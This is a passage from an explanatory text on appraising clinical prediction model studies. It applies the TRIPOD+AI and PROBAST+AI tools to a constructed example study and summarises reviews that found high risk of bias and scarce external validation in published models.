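Two tools help readers judge such studies. One is the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist of what authors should report about a prediction model. Authors should explain how they chose the sample size and why it was sufficient for both developing and evaluating the model. They should also state who was eligible, why any data were omitted, and how the data were divided between training and testing. The team in the constructed example could meet all these requirements by openly reporting its 48 patients, its 100 discarded episodes and its lack of external validation, but the study would still have these weaknesses.

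PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging the quality of a study. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it (*Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, April 2026). The questions cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Those on analysis deal with sample size, validation, missing data, leakage and overfitting (*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, June 2026). If any one area has a high risk of bias, the overall rating is also high risk (*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, September 2026).

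The constructed study would almost certainly get that rating. Reviewers using the original PROBAST, which Riley and colleagues recommend for choosing validation data, check whether the data came from an appropriate source, such as a cohort or trial for predicting future events or a cross-sectional study for diagnosis. A group of cases with hand-picked controls is none of these. Reviewers also check whether all exclusions were appropriate, so a team that dropped patients for poor recordings would have to justify doing so. The small sample would be enough on its own to make the analysis fail.

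Recent reviews have found a high risk of bias and little external validation among many published models. In *Machine Learning for Predicting Venous Thromboembolism After Joint Arthroplasty* (February 2026), every model had a high risk of bias. *Risk prediction models for venous thromboembolism in stroke* (April 2026) covers seven studies with AUCs from 0.78 to 0.98. None of the studies included external validation or reported a calibration slope. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, an October 2026 review of infections in dialysis patients, rated five of seven models at high risk of bias and two at unclear risk. Only one of the seven was externally validated, or three under a looser definition.

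When almost every study gets the worst risk-of-bias rating, the rating does not show which results are furthest from the truth, so a reader still has to look at the reasons for it. Those reasons can matter even when the study is an external validation. *Predicting short- to medium-term care home admission risk in older adults* (2024) rated eight of nine validation studies at high risk of bias. Seven of the nine recorded fewer than 100 events, and only one reported calibration.
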